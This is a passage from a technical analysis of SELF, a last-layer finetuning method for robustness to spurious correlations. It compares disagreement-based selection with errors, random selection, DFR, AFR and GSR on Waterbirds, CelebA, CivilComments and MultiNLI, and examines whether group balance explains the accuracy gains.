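| Waterbirds | 95% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
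| CelebA | 55% | 9.7 | 2.3 |
| CivilComments | 62% | 4.3 | 4.9 |

On Waterbirds, the background only has to be a slightly stronger signal than the bird for the network to rely on it early in training. Early reliance on the spurious feature is much less certain on the other two datasets, because there the feature only weakly predicts the label.

The theorem doesn't specify how long the initial period lasts, so it may end long before the first checkpoint that SELF uses. Fazla and Hashemi's approximation of how the rates change at the start implies that the minority margin falls more and more slowly at first whenever their condition holds. This is consistent with a later recovery but doesn't prove one. Assuming a constant kernel is also questionable here, since Fort and colleagues found that the kernel changes fastest in the first few epochs.

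In a second version of the analysis, each example has its own feature strengths. The network's prediction for a minority image with a very clear bird and a faint background can then improve from the start of training. An early network may classify this image correctly, so a search for early errors would miss it.

### Accuracy that falls during training

Just Train Twice assumes that accuracy on the worst group starts low and improves. In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on the CivilComments validation set instead fell as ERM training went on.

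If the early network classifies a toxic comment correctly and the final one gets it wrong, a method that selects the early network's errors will miss the comment, but one that selects disagreements can still find it. LaBonte and colleagues expect disagreement to work in this case as long as the two networks differ enough in how much they rely on the spurious feature.

The argument is sound for comments like this one, but it explains only part of the results. The early network's errors on CivilComments contained a larger share of the worst group than the disagreements did, but finetuning on the errors gave much lower worst-group accuracy. A shortage of worst-group comments therefore can't explain the lower accuracy.

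In their 2024 paper, LaBonte and colleagues attributed the fall in accuracy to the upsampling they used to balance the classes. Over ten epochs, the network trains on each toxic comment about 44 times and each neutral comment about 6 times. Over 20 epochs on CelebA, it trains on each image of a blond person about 67 times and each image of a non-blond person about 12 times. When the researchers trained three times longer than usual on CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell further than it had in 2023.

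Their explanation, overfitting to the smaller group within the smaller class, fits CelebA better than CivilComments. In CivilComments, the worst group is the larger of the two toxic groups, so overfitting to toxic comments in general seems more likely.

If so, the two checkpoints on CivilComments differ mainly in how much they have memorized, not in how they weigh core against spurious features. A network that has memorized details of its training comments can lose accuracy on new toxic comments of both kinds, so disagreement would pick out toxic comments in general.

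The decline is avoidable. LaBonte and colleagues got 77.6% worst-group accuracy on CivilComments by discarding neutral comments until they outnumbered toxic ones by 3 to 1, and then upsampling the toxic ones. On CelebA, they got their best result, 74.1%, by discarding non-blond faces until the classes were equal. They conclude that methods like Just Train Twice may be justified only with suitable class balancing. Well-tuned early stopping also seemed to reduce the decline, so the early checkpoint may be the better network to keep.

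### Choosing the checkpoint

SELF chooses between checkpoints at 10%, 20% and 50% of training. LaBonte and colleagues lowered the learning rate during each run, so these checkpoints are effectively later than the percentages suggest. If the rate falls to zero, the first half of training accounts for 82% of the learning rate summed over all steps with the cosine schedule they used for images, and 75% with the linear schedule they used for text. The first 10% of training accounts for about 20% of that sum with either schedule.

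Stopping far too early would make the method select the examples that the final network classifies most confidently, most of which are in the majority group. A network that has learned almost nothing gives each of two classes a probability near 0.5, so its total variation distance from the final network is about $|p - 0.5|$, where $p$ is the final network's probability for either class. This distance is 0.49 for an image that the final network classifies with 99% confidence and 0.10 for one it classifies with 60% confidence.

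This is unlikely to happen with the checkpoints that SELF uses. At 10% of training, the networks have taken about 1,500 steps on Waterbirds, 3,300 on CelebA, 12,900 on MultiNLI and 16,800 on CivilComments. The greater risk is that even the first checkpoint comes too late, especially for pretrained networks, which may learn the core feature quickly. All three options skip the first tenth of training, when simplicity bias should make networks rely most on the spurious feature.

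As the early checkpoint moves closer to the end of training, the two networks become more alike and random fluctuations make up more of the difference between them. In the table for $\lambda = 0.95$, the minority distance falls from 0.92 to 0.16 as the checkpoint moves later. It is still 19 times the majority distance, but the same amount of noise can more easily hide the smaller gap. Noise also affects examples near $p = 0.5$ most, because a small change $\delta$ in the score changes a probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. A very late checkpoint would therefore mostly select examples the final network is uncertain about, and the final network's entropy would give a similar ranking without a second checkpoint.

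The best stopping point between these extremes depends on how quickly the network learns each feature, which is unknown when the spurious feature is unknown. LaBonte and colleagues used group labels to choose the stopping point. Worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any class, could possibly replace them because it needs only class labels. In the 2024 experiments, they found that selecting a class-balancing method by worst-class accuracy gave the same choice as selecting by worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, but they didn't use worst-class accuracy to choose a checkpoint for SELF.

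## Finetuning the last layer on the disagreements

Selecting examples by disagreement is the first half of SELF, and the second half is finetuning the final network's last layer on them. LaBonte and colleagues ran the whole procedure as follows:

1. Select the $n$ held-out examples with the highest disagreement scores, and have a person label their classes.
2. Freeze the features and finetune the last layer on these examples, drawing equally from each class. This takes 250 steps for images and 500 for text.
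3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 with other settings, and use the group-labeled half of the validation set to choose the best network.

The settings in step 3 are the checkpoint, $n$ and the learning rate. With three values of each, there are 27 combinations.

Class balancing in step 2 is important when the classes are very unequal. When LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on the whole held-out set, worst-group accuracy was 41.9% on CelebA and 57.6% on CivilComments without class balancing, and 73.7% and 80.4% with it.

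### Why SELF finetunes instead of retraining

To avoid overfitting on a small reweighting set, LaBonte and colleagues started from the ERM weights instead of a new layer, which DFR uses. Overfitting is a real risk on Waterbirds, where 250 steps with batches of 32 images amount to 8,000 draws. If $n$ is 20, the last layer trains on each selected image about 400 times.

The gradient shows how the starting weights help. Let $W_k$ be the last layer's weights for class $k$. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ on a batch $B$ changes them by

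$$\Delta W_k = \frac{\eta}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} \left(\mathbf{1}[y_i = k] - p_k(x_i)\right) \phi(x_i)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y_i = k]$ is 1 if the example belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise. Every step adds multiples of the selected examples' feature vectors. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so 20 images can move the weights in at most 20 of 2,048 directions. In all other directions the finetuned layer keeps what it learned from the full training set, apart from a slight shrinkage due to weight decay. A new layer that started at zero would have no weight in those directions at all.

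LaBonte and colleagues didn't compare finetuning with retraining on the same selected examples, so it is unclear how much the choice to finetune contributes to the results.

The formula also shows that confident mistakes have the most influence, because the term in brackets is $1 - p_{\text{correct}}$ for the correct class. A mislabeled example therefore changes the weights about as much as any example can.

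### Worst-group accuracy

LaBonte and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for the image datasets and BERT, a pretrained language model, for the text datasets. The table gives the mean worst-group accuracy and standard deviation over three random seeds. The class-balanced ERM model in the first row was trained on the held-out set as well as the training set.

| Method | Held-out labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
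|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM | all classes | 81.9 ± 3.4 | 67.2 ± 5.6 | 61.4 ± 0.7 | 69.2 ± 1.6 |
| Class-balanced last-layer retraining | all classes | 92.6 ± 0.8 | 73.7 ± 2.8 | 80.4 ± 0.8 | 64.7 ± 1.1 |
| SELF, random selection | $n$ classes | 91.1 ± 1.9 | 80.2 ± 6.4 | 80.5 ± 1.6 | 65.0 ± 4.0 |
| SELF, errors of the final network | all classes | 92.6 ± 0.8 | 83.0 ± 6.1 | 62.7 ± 4.6 | 72.2 ± 2.2 |
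| SELF, errors of the early network | all classes | 92.2 ± 0.7 | 80.4 ± 3.9 | 65.8 ± 7.6 | 73.3 ± 1.2 |
| SELF, dropout disagreement | $n$ classes | 92.3 ± 0.5 | 85.7 ± 1.6 | 69.9 ± 5.2 | 68.7 ± 3.4 |
| SELF, early-stop disagreement | $n$ classes | 93.0 ± 0.3 | 83.9 ± 0.9 | 79.1 ± 2.1 | 70.7 ± 2.5 |
| DFR (their version) | all classes and groups | 92.4 ± 0.9 | 87.0 ± 1.1 | 81.8 ± 1.6 | 70.8 ± 0.8 |

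Early-stop disagreement comes first only on Waterbirds, by 0.4 points. Dropout disagreement does better on CelebA, random selection does better on CivilComments, and selecting by either kind of error does better on MultiNLI. But early-stop disagreement is the most consistent: it is never more than 2.6 points below the best version of SELF, while every other selection rule is at least 8 points behind on some dataset.

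Some of these rankings are uncertain because an appendix to the same paper lists rounded accuracies that conflict with the table, including 79% for dropout disagreement on CivilComments and 65% for the final network's errors on MultiNLI. With those figures, dropout would match early stopping on CivilComments, and selecting errors would lose its advantage on MultiNLI. According to the acknowledgments, a reader caught an error in earlier code, so the appendix may contain results from before the correction.

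Random selection is the most informative baseline because it uses the same number of labels and the same finetuning. Early-stop disagreement scores 1.9 points higher than random selection on Waterbirds, 3.7 higher on CelebA and 5.7 higher on MultiNLI, but 1.4 lower on CivilComments. The standard errors of these differences, calculated from the spread between runs, are about 1.1, 3.7, 2.7 and 1.5 points respectively. The largest difference is about two standard errors, which is weak evidence with only three runs per method. Averaged over the four datasets, disagreement scores 81.7%, random selection 79.2% and DFR 83.0%.

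The gain over class-balanced retraining on the whole held-out set is clearer, at 10.2 points on CelebA (about 18 of the 180 blond men in the test set) and 6.0 points on MultiNLI. But on CelebA, finetuning on random examples accounts for 6.5 of those points on average, so that part of the gain can't come from choosing better examples. It may come from starting at the ERM weights, or from tuning, since LaBonte and colleagues tuned $n$ and the learning rate for random selection but used fixed settings for class-balanced retraining. On MultiNLI, random selection adds only 0.3 points.

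Another strong baseline on MultiNLI is to add the held-out data to the training set and run ERM on everything. This gives 69.2%, only 1.5 points less than disagreement, although it requires a label for every held-out pair of sentences.

LaBonte and colleagues also list results for earlier methods that use group labels only for tuning. Correct-n-Contrast, which trains the network to give similar features to examples of the same class, reached 88.8% on CelebA, well above every version of SELF. On CivilComments, ERM with reweighted classes and tuned early stopping reached 78.9%, almost the same as SELF's 79.1%, without finetuning on selected comments.

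### Average accuracy and the number of labels

The next table gives average accuracy on the test sets.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.2 ± 0.7 | 94.4 ± 0.2 | 92.0 ± 0.2 | 81.8 ± 0.2 |
| Class-balanced last-layer retraining | 94.8 ± 0.3 | 93.6 ± 0.2 | 87.1 ± 0.0 | 82.0 ± 0.2 |
| SELF, early-stop disagreement | 94.0 ± 1.7 | 91.7 ± 0.4 | 87.7 ± 0.6 | 81.2 ± 0.7 |
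| DFR (their version) | 94.9 ± 0.3 | 92.6 ± 0.5 | 87.5 ± 0.2 | 81.7 ± 0.2 |

SELF's average accuracy is lower than ERM's by 4.3 points on CivilComments, 2.7 on CelebA and 0.6 on MultiNLI, and DFR's losses are similar. On CelebA, the loss is a net increase of about 540 misclassified faces, three times the number of blond men in the test set. Average accuracy rises on Waterbirds because half of the test images have a mismatched background. If the test set had the same proportions as the training set, the rise would shrink or turn into a loss.

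LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy tended to rise with $n$ for all versions of SELF, except on MultiNLI, possibly because the rest of the MultiNLI pool isn't useful for retraining. Class-balanced retraining on the whole MultiNLI pool gives 64.7%, lower than the 67.4% that ERM reaches on the training set alone. On the other three datasets, retraining on the whole pool improves on ERM.

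More data can't always be better on CelebA either. SELF gets 83.9% with at most 500 faces, while class-balanced retraining gets 73.7% with all 9,934. Unless finetuning instead of retraining explains the whole gap, accuracy must peak at some size in between and then fall.

According to the paper's abstract, SELF nearly matches DFR with less than 3% of the held-out class labels. This must be a total over all four datasets, because on Waterbirds even the minimum of 20 labels is 3.3% of the pool. Selecting 500 examples from each dataset would use 2,000 of 74,355 labels, or 2.7%. The paper also describes requests for "as few as 20 labels", but the accuracies in the first table probably required more than that on most datasets, because accuracy tends to rise with $n$. Random selection saves just as many labels, so disagreement is only worth using if it gives higher accuracy.

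### Accuracy on the selected examples

To see why finetuning on errors works so badly on CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues measured how many of the selected examples the network classified correctly after finetuning. For each method, they used the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

| Selection | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
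| Random | 96.3 ± 0.2 | 90.6 ± 9.2 | 91.1 ± 7.8 | 86.7 ± 11.6 |
| Errors of the final network | 94.6 ± 1.6 | 25.3 ± 21.9 | 0.4 ± 0.2 | 0.2 ± 0.3 |
| Errors of the early network | 91.3 ± 7.5 | 28.5 ± 24.7 | 1.1 ± 2.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Dropout disagreement | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 98.7 ± 1.5 | 50.9 ± 6.3 | 68.3 ± 24.7 |
| Early-stop disagreement | 97.0 ± 2.0 | 79.9 ± 9.2 | 58.1 ± 3.3 | 52.6 ± 2.5 |

On the two text datasets, finetuning corrected almost none of the errors it trained on. ERM misclassifies about 8% of comments, or roughly 1,800 in the CivilComments pool, so the 500 with the highest loss were all errors. Finetuning for 500 steps raised accuracy on them from 0% to only 0.4%.

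Waterbirds looks different because its pool is small. ERM gets about 60 of the 600 images wrong, so a selected set larger than that has to include images the network already classifies correctly.

LaBonte and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the misclassified points "cannot be fit without changing the features". On CivilComments, which has two classes, swapping the last layer's weights for the two classes would reverse every prediction and raise accuracy on the selected errors from 0% to 100%. On MultiNLI, BERT gives the last layer 768 features, and a linear layer can generally fit any 500 examples in that many dimensions.

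Finetuning only on the final network's errors pushes the last layer towards reversing itself, so fitting those errors would ruin the predictions on everything else. Tuning keeps the settings with the best worst-group accuracy, so it probably favored settings that changed the last layer too little to fit the errors. The result on CivilComments supports this, since finetuning on the final network's errors gives 62.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 60.2% for class-balanced ERM on the training set.

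However, finetuning can help even when training accuracy is low. On MultiNLI, SELF misclassified all of the early network's errors after finetuning on them, but worst-group accuracy rose from 67.4% to 73.3%, the highest in the first table. The weights must have moved in a useful direction, but not far enough to correct the selected examples. Something else about the CivilComments errors must therefore explain why they help so little, possibly mislabeled or ambiguous comments.

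For disagreements, the accuracies of 58% and 53% on the text datasets are hard to interpret without knowing the accuracy before finetuning. When the two networks predict different classes for a comment, one of them must be right, so the final network could have classified about half of the selected comments correctly before finetuning. If so, finetuning changed little here too.

The results on the text datasets are broadly consistent with LaBonte and colleagues' view that errors are the hardest points and disagreements are the most uncertain. After finetuning, the network is wrong on nearly all the selected errors and right on a little over half of the selected early-stop disagreements. But random selection does at least as well as disagreement on CivilComments, and most random comments are neither difficult nor uncertain. The benefit there may come from avoiding the hardest comments rather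 than choosing uncertain ones.

### Later comparisons

Other researchers have since run SELF as a baseline. The closest replication is on CelebA. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, got a worst-group accuracy of 82.6 ± 2.3% with SELF, close to the original 83.9%. They compared it with three other methods that retrain the last layer:

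- DFR reached 87.5 ± 1.3%.
- Group-robust sample reweighting (GSR) reached 85.7 ± 2.6%. This method comes from Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*. It uses a set of group-labeled examples to learn a weight for every example in a larger set without group labels.
- Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), the method of Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, reached 80.7 ± 2.1%. It retrains on the whole held-out set, with more weight on examples for which the final network gives the correct class a low probability.

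SELF's accuracy on blond men, the worst group, is 4.9 points below DFR's, a difference of about nine test examples. When Pan and colleagues gave all four groups equal weight, the two methods averaged almost the same accuracy, 90.5% for SELF and 90.9% for DFR. This implies that the other three groups averaged 93.2% with SELF and 92.0% with DFR, so DFR's higher accuracy on the worst group comes with slightly lower accuracy on the others.

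*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) compares SELF with its own selection rule, EVaLS, which takes the $k$ highest-loss and $k$ lowest-loss held-out examples from each class. The table below uses the version of EVaLS that, like SELF, needs group labels for tuning. The AFR and DFR figures for Waterbirds and CivilComments come from earlier papers.

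| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 18.7 ± 2.0 | 61.2 ± 3.6 |
| AFR | 90.4 ± 1.1 | 80.2 ± 2.0 | 68.7 ± 0.6 |
| SELF | 91.6 ± 1.4 | 83.2 ± 0.8 | 66.0 ± 1.7 |
| EVaLS | 89.4 ± 0.3 | 83.5 ± 1.7 | 68.0 ± 0.5 |
| DFR | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 79.6 ± 2.2 | 70.1 ± 0.8 |

UrbanCars is the most interesting column because it is a new dataset for SELF. Its pictures of cars have two spurious features, the background and a second object, but the group labels cover only one of them. DFR can balance only labeled groups. SELF selects examples without group labels and beats DFR by 3.6 points. EVaLS does equally well, so the advantage isn't specific to disagreement.

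SELF's 66.0% on CivilComments and the original 79.1% probably measure different things, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the result failed to replicate. The DFR figure in the table is the one Kirichenko and colleagues got with 16 overlapping groups, so SELF's figure is probably for those groups too. In the table, SELF is 4.1 points below DFR and also below AFR and EVaLS. In the original experiments, which used four groups, it was 2.7 points below DFR.

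SELF also depends on correct class labels for the examples it selects. In experiments from *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024), SELF performed well with clean labels but got worse quickly as the share of wrong labels grew.

*GradTune* (Kenfack, Aïvodji and Kahou, 2025) also finetunes the last layer, but selects held-out examples by the size of their gradients rather than by disagreement. It uses the examples with the largest gradients because it observed that minority examples tend to have larger ones. The paper reports competitive results on four benchmarks without group labels for training or validation.

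If the gradient covers only the last layer's weights and there are two classes, its size is $\sqrt{2}\,(1 - p_{\text{correct}})\,\|\phi(x)\|$, so the ranking depends on how wrong the prediction is and how large the features are. GradTune would then be closer to selecting errors than to selecting disagreements, and it would need a class label for every example to rank them.

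## Whether better group balance explains the accuracy gain

Finetuning on disagreements may raise worst-group accuracy because the selected set contains more minority examples. SELF would then be a substitute for DFR that needs fewer annotations. But SELF also balances the classes and changes the last layer only slightly, and the selected examples may be useful for reasons unrelated to their group. Random selection came within four points of disagreement-based selection on CelebA and slightly beat it on CivilComments, so the choice of examples can't explain the whole gain.

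These explanations overlap, because balancing the classes also changes the group proportions. In the CelebA pool, class balancing raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 3.0%. DFR uses 25%, which would require men to make up half of the blond people instead of 6%. Disagreement can improve on class balancing only by raising the share of blond men or by choosing better examples within each group.

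LaBonte and colleagues retrained on the whole held-out pool, and their results separate the effect of balancing classes from that of balancing groups. On CelebA, going from no balancing to equal groups raised worst-group accuracy by 45 points, and class balancing alone accounted for 32 of them. On CivilComments, it accounted for 23 of 24 points. MultiNLI's classes are already equal, so its entire 6-point gain came from balancing the groups.

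### Varying the group ratio

The strongest case for group balance comes from an experiment in which Hill and colleagues controlled it. They removed examples until each class had a chosen ratio of minority to majority examples (0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1). At a ratio of 0.05, minority examples make up 4.8% of the class, and at 1 they make up half. They set the ratio separately for the training set and the held-out set, and kept the classes equal in size and the amount of data in each stage constant. To make the comparison fair, they also trained the ERM networks on the held-out data.

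Retraining the last layer gave significant gains only when the held-out set had a higher ratio than the training set, and the reverse also held. Retraining at a given ratio gave about the same worst-group accuracy as ERM trained at that ratio, most clearly on CivilComments. The pattern also appeared on Waterbirds and CelebA with a Swin Transformer, a different type of image network.

Hill and colleagues summarize the match with correlation coefficients, which average 0.93 on Waterbirds, nearly 1 on CivilComments, 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA. One of the five CelebA coefficients is 0.35. The correlations are between ERM's worst-group accuracy and the retrained network's, not between balance and accuracy, so the pattern of gains and losses is more direct evidence. If each coefficient was computed from five points, one per ratio, it has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant.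 None of the MultiNLI coefficients and only one of the CelebA coefficients exceed that threshold.

Hill and colleagues had started with a different hypothesis, based on neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge to the class average. Majority examples dominate that average, so the ERM classifier would be biased toward them. Features of held-out examples don't collapse in this way. Retraining on them might therefore find the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which can be more robust. The evidence went against this at each step:

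- The features didn't collapse, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps.
- The retrained layer was still far from the widest-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps.
- A group's smallest margin on held-out data was a poor predictor of its test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

Hill and colleagues concluded that last-layer retraining succeeds mainly because of better group balance. Zhang (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a master's thesis, *Group Robustness under the Microscope*, but Zhang coauthored their paper, so this isn't independent support.

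Hill and colleagues classify disagreement in SELF as a stand-in for group balancing, but their experiment didn't include SELF. It shows that better balance helps, but it doesn't show that SELF works by improving balance. Hill and colleagues also concede that the specific data selected may matter in a few cases on CelebA and CivilComments, where retraining beat every version of ERM.

### Gains with the same group balance

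An earlier result seems to contradict this conclusion. LaBonte and colleagues split the training set at random, ran ERM on 95% of it, and retrained the last layer on the other 5%. Both parts had the same group proportions, and they balanced the classes in both stages. Compared with ERM on the full training set, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.3% to 74.1% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 80.7% on CivilComments. It barely changed on Waterbirds and fell by 3 points on MultiNLI. They called the gains a "free lunch" and left their cause as an open question.

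Hill and colleagues attribute the accuracy gain to a weak baseline. Balancing the classes by upsampling lowers ERM's performance on CelebA and CivilComments, and retraining only the last layer reverses the drop because a linear layer on fixed features isn't unstable in the same way. This explanation fits the CelebA results well, since the best class-balanced ERM in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* also reached 74.1%. On CivilComments, the best ERM reached 77.6%, so reversing the drop explains most of the gain.

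This matters for SELF because it starts from similar networks. SELF beats class-balanced ERM by 17.6 points on CelebA, and about 8 of those points may come from repair. On CivilComments, retraining on a random 5% of the training data did slightly better than SELF, so repair could explain the entire gain there.

The accuracy gain seems to depend on retraining with data that the network hasn't seen. When LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on the original training set with balanced classes, accuracy stayed at 66.9% on CelebA and 61.9% on CivilComments. Neither class balance nor group balance explains this difference between seen and unseen data.

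### How much worst-group data retraining needs

LaBonte and colleagues also varied the share of worst-group data while keeping the size of the reweighting set fixed. On CelebA they began with 92 faces from each of the four groups, or 368 in total. They then replaced some of the blond men with blond women, so each class kept 184 faces. Keeping 5% of the blond men leaves about 5 of the 92, or roughly 1% of the set, and keeping 12.5% leaves about 12, or 3%.

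The table gives worst-group accuracy after retraining. The first row is the ERM network before retraining.

| Worst-group data kept | Blond men in the CelebA set | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no retraining | | 44.1 | 72.4 | 63.8 | 67.4 |
| 2.5% | 0.6% | 61.1 | 53.5 | 75.3 | 67.3 |
| 5% | 1.3% | 62.8 | 53.5 | 75.4 | 67.4 |
| 12.5% | 3.1% | 72.0 | 63.1 | 75.5 | 67.6 |
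| 25% | 6.3% | 78.2 | 73.6 | 75.5 | 67.8 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 83.7 | 83.2 | 75.8 | 67.9 |
| 100% | 25% | 88.7 | 90.4 | 76.1 | 68.3 |

On CelebA, the results support both explanations. Accuracy rises by 17 points with almost no blond men in the set, probably because the classes are balanced, and by another 28 points as the share of blond men grows to 25%. On Waterbirds, group balance is decisive. The lowest settings leave almost no minority images, so the background predicts the class in nearly every image and retraining makes the network worse.

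LaBonte and colleagues found that accuracy on CivilComments barely changes with the share of worst-group data, while Hill and colleagues found a strong effect of group balance on the same dataset. Both results can be right because the two experiments changed different groups. LaBonte and colleagues removed toxic comments that mention an identity, which Hill and colleagues count as a majority group.

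All the MultiNLI figures are within a point of ERM's, so this retraining may have been too light to show any effect of balance. Balancing the groups across the whole MultiNLI pool did help, as noted above.

LaBonte and colleagues write that the first 25% of worst-group data brings 67% of the improvement over ERM, averaged over the datasets. Their table gives 56% for the first 25% and 67% for the first 37.5%. The average also gives MultiNLI the same weight as CelebA, although MultiNLI's total improvement is only 0.9 points.

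### Why SELF beats these figures on CelebA

SELF's disagreement set on CelebA is 2% blond men and gives 83.9% worst-group accuracy. The sets in the table with about 1% and 3% blond men give 62.8% and 72.0%, while random selection, with 0.9% blond men, gives 80.2 ± 6.4%. At first sight, something other than the share of blond men seems to explain SELF's gain of 12 to 21 points and the nearly equal gain from random selection.

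Part of this gap comes from how the shares are counted. The sets in the ablation already have balanced classes, while SELF balances the classes only when it draws examples for finetuning. Blond men who make up 0.9% of a random set therefore make up 3.0% of the examples drawn from it. Random selection should therefore be compared with the 72.0% in the table, which reduces its gap from about 18 points to 8.

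For disagreement, the corrected share depends on how many of the selected faces are blond. If a third are, blond men make up 3% of the draws. If only 15% are, as in the pool, they make up 6.5%. The table gives about 72% and 78% for these shares, so SELF is still 6 to 12 points higher. Several differences between the experiments could account for this:

- **Finetuning:** SELF adjusts the existing last layer, while the ablation retrains it.
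- **Tuning:** LaBonte and colleagues tuned SELF's settings but used fixed ones in the ablation.
- **Starting network:** The ablation started from ERM without class balancing. When LaBonte and colleagues retrained on the whole pool, this choice made a difference of 2.6 points (71.1% compared with 73.7%).
- **Set size:** The ablation used 368 faces throughout, and SELF used up to 500. Size alone seems to matter little for retraining, since 368 faces with 3.1% blond men gave 72.0% and the whole pool of 9,934, with nearly the same mix after class balancing, gave 71.1%.

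Finetuning and tuning are the most likely causes of the accuracy gain, and random selection benefits from both. The choice of examples can explain only disagreement's 3.7-point lead over random selection, which is no larger than its standard error. Better balance could easily produce a lead of this size, since doubling the share of blond men from 3.1% to 6.3% added 6.2 points in the ablation, but the lead could also be due to chance.

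The results on the other datasets don't follow group balance closely either. On Waterbirds, random selection with class balancing gives nearly equal groups. Disagreement selects a less balanced set, with 67% minority images, and still scores 1.9 points higher. On CivilComments, the final network's errors contain far more of the worst group than random examples do, but give much lower accuracy. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that group balance doesn't fully explain the performance of last-layer retraining, and that the specific data selected probably matter too.

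### Balancing through loss weights

AFR, the method of Qiu and colleagues, balances the held-out data by weighting the examples. If the final network gives example $i$'s correct class $y_i$ the probability $\hat{p}_i$, the example's weight in the loss is

$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_j}}$$

where $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$. At $\gamma = 0$, this is ordinary class balancing. Larger values shift weight to examples that the network gets wrong. At $\gamma = 4.4$, an example with $\hat{p} = 0.01$ counts 75 times as much as one from the same class with $\hat{p} = 0.99$. Like SELF, AFR starts from the ERM last layer, and a penalty keeps the new weights close to the old ones.

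On Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues used held-out data with the same skew as the training set. At $\gamma = 4.4$, the four groups received 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, so the minority groups' share rose from about 5% to 46%. AFR reached 90.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 72.6% for ERM.

No value of $\gamma$ balanced the groups on CelebA. Blond women are the second-worst group and far outnumber blond men, so they get most of the extra weight, and accuracy on non-blond women drops when $\gamma$ is high. AFR reached 82.0% on CelebA, while weights that made all four groups count equally reached up to 86%. This comparison supports the balance explanation better than most because only the weights changed, while the features and held-out faces stayed the same. It suggests that better balance adds about 4 points on CelebA once the last layer has adapted to the errors.

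Qiu and colleagues also trained a neural network to find the weights that balance the groups best, given only the final network's predictions and the class labels. That network couldn't balance CelebA either, so the obstacle is missing information rather than AFR's formula. SELF also uses the early network's predictions, so this limit doesn't strictly apply to it, but a set with 2% blond men isn't close to balanced.

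### When equal groups are not best

Equal groups are a natural target, but they don't always give the highest worst-group accuracy. In the experiment by Hill and colleagues, accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size. Qiao and colleagues found something similar with GSR, which learns the weights instead of fixing them by a formula:

1. Set aside 10% of the training data and run ERM on the rest.
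2. Retrain the last layer on the data set aside, starting with equal weights.
3. Estimate how a little more weight on each example would change the loss of each group in a separate, group-labeled target set.
4. Raise the weights of examples that help the groups with high loss, lower the others, and repeat from step 2.

Step 3 uses an influence function, a formula for how a trained model responds to a small change in the weight of one example. For example $i$ with weight $w_i$ and group $g$ with average loss $L_g$, it is

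$$\frac{dL_g}{dw_i} = -\nabla L_g^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i$$

Here $\nabla L_g$ and $\nabla \ell_i$ are the gradients of the group's loss and the example's loss with respect to the last layer, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. If the value is negative, giving the example more weight would lower the group's loss. The formula is exact for small changes because retraining a last layer with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution.

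The minority groups gained weight, but the groups' total weights weren't equal in the best networks. GSR beat DFR by 78.5% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and by 71.7% to 70.1% on CivilComments with 16 groups. They tied on Waterbirds, and DFR led on CelebA by 88.3% to 87.0%. DFR retrains on validation data and GSR on part of the training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of equal group weights.

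The learned weights also varied widely within each group, which suggests that the particular examples matter. When Qiao and colleagues assigned wrong class labels to up to 40% of the examples, nearly all the mislabeled minority images in Waterbirds received weights close to zero, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. A minority-group example is therefore not useful if its label is wrong.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, give a statistical reason why equal weights can be too much. If a dataset has few minority examples, giving them half the total weight makes the model depend heavily on the details of those few. They work this out for a linear regression with two groups whose outcomes differ by a constant $a$. Let minority examples be a fraction $p$ of the $n$ training examples, with $d$ features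 and noise variance $\sigma^2$. If the groups are equally common in the test data, the best total weight for the minority is approximately

$$p^* = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta p}{1 + \eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\sigma^2 (d+1)}{n\,a^2\,p(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.05$, $d = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = a^2 = 1$, the best weight is 36% for 500 examples and 48% for 5,000. The result is for average loss rather than worst-group accuracy, and the approximation needs many more examples than features, so it does not give a best weight for SELF.

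Under the formula, balancing the groups by adding minority examples is still different from balancing them by putting a lot of weight on a few, and only the latter causes the problem. If half the examples already come from the minority, $p^*$ is one half for any $n$. A selection rule that finds additional minority examples avoids the problem, whereas AFR can only reweight the ones it has.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

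LaBonte and colleagues ask whether disagreement or errors would work better if both gave the same group balance. To test this, an experimenter could use group labels to build several finetuning sets with identical group counts, and use each selection rule only to choose which members of each group to include. On CelebA, for example, every set could have 500 faces, 10 of them blond men. One set would contain the faces with the highest disagreement in each group, another those with the highest loss, and a third a random sample from each group. Each finetuning run would start from the same network and use the same settings.

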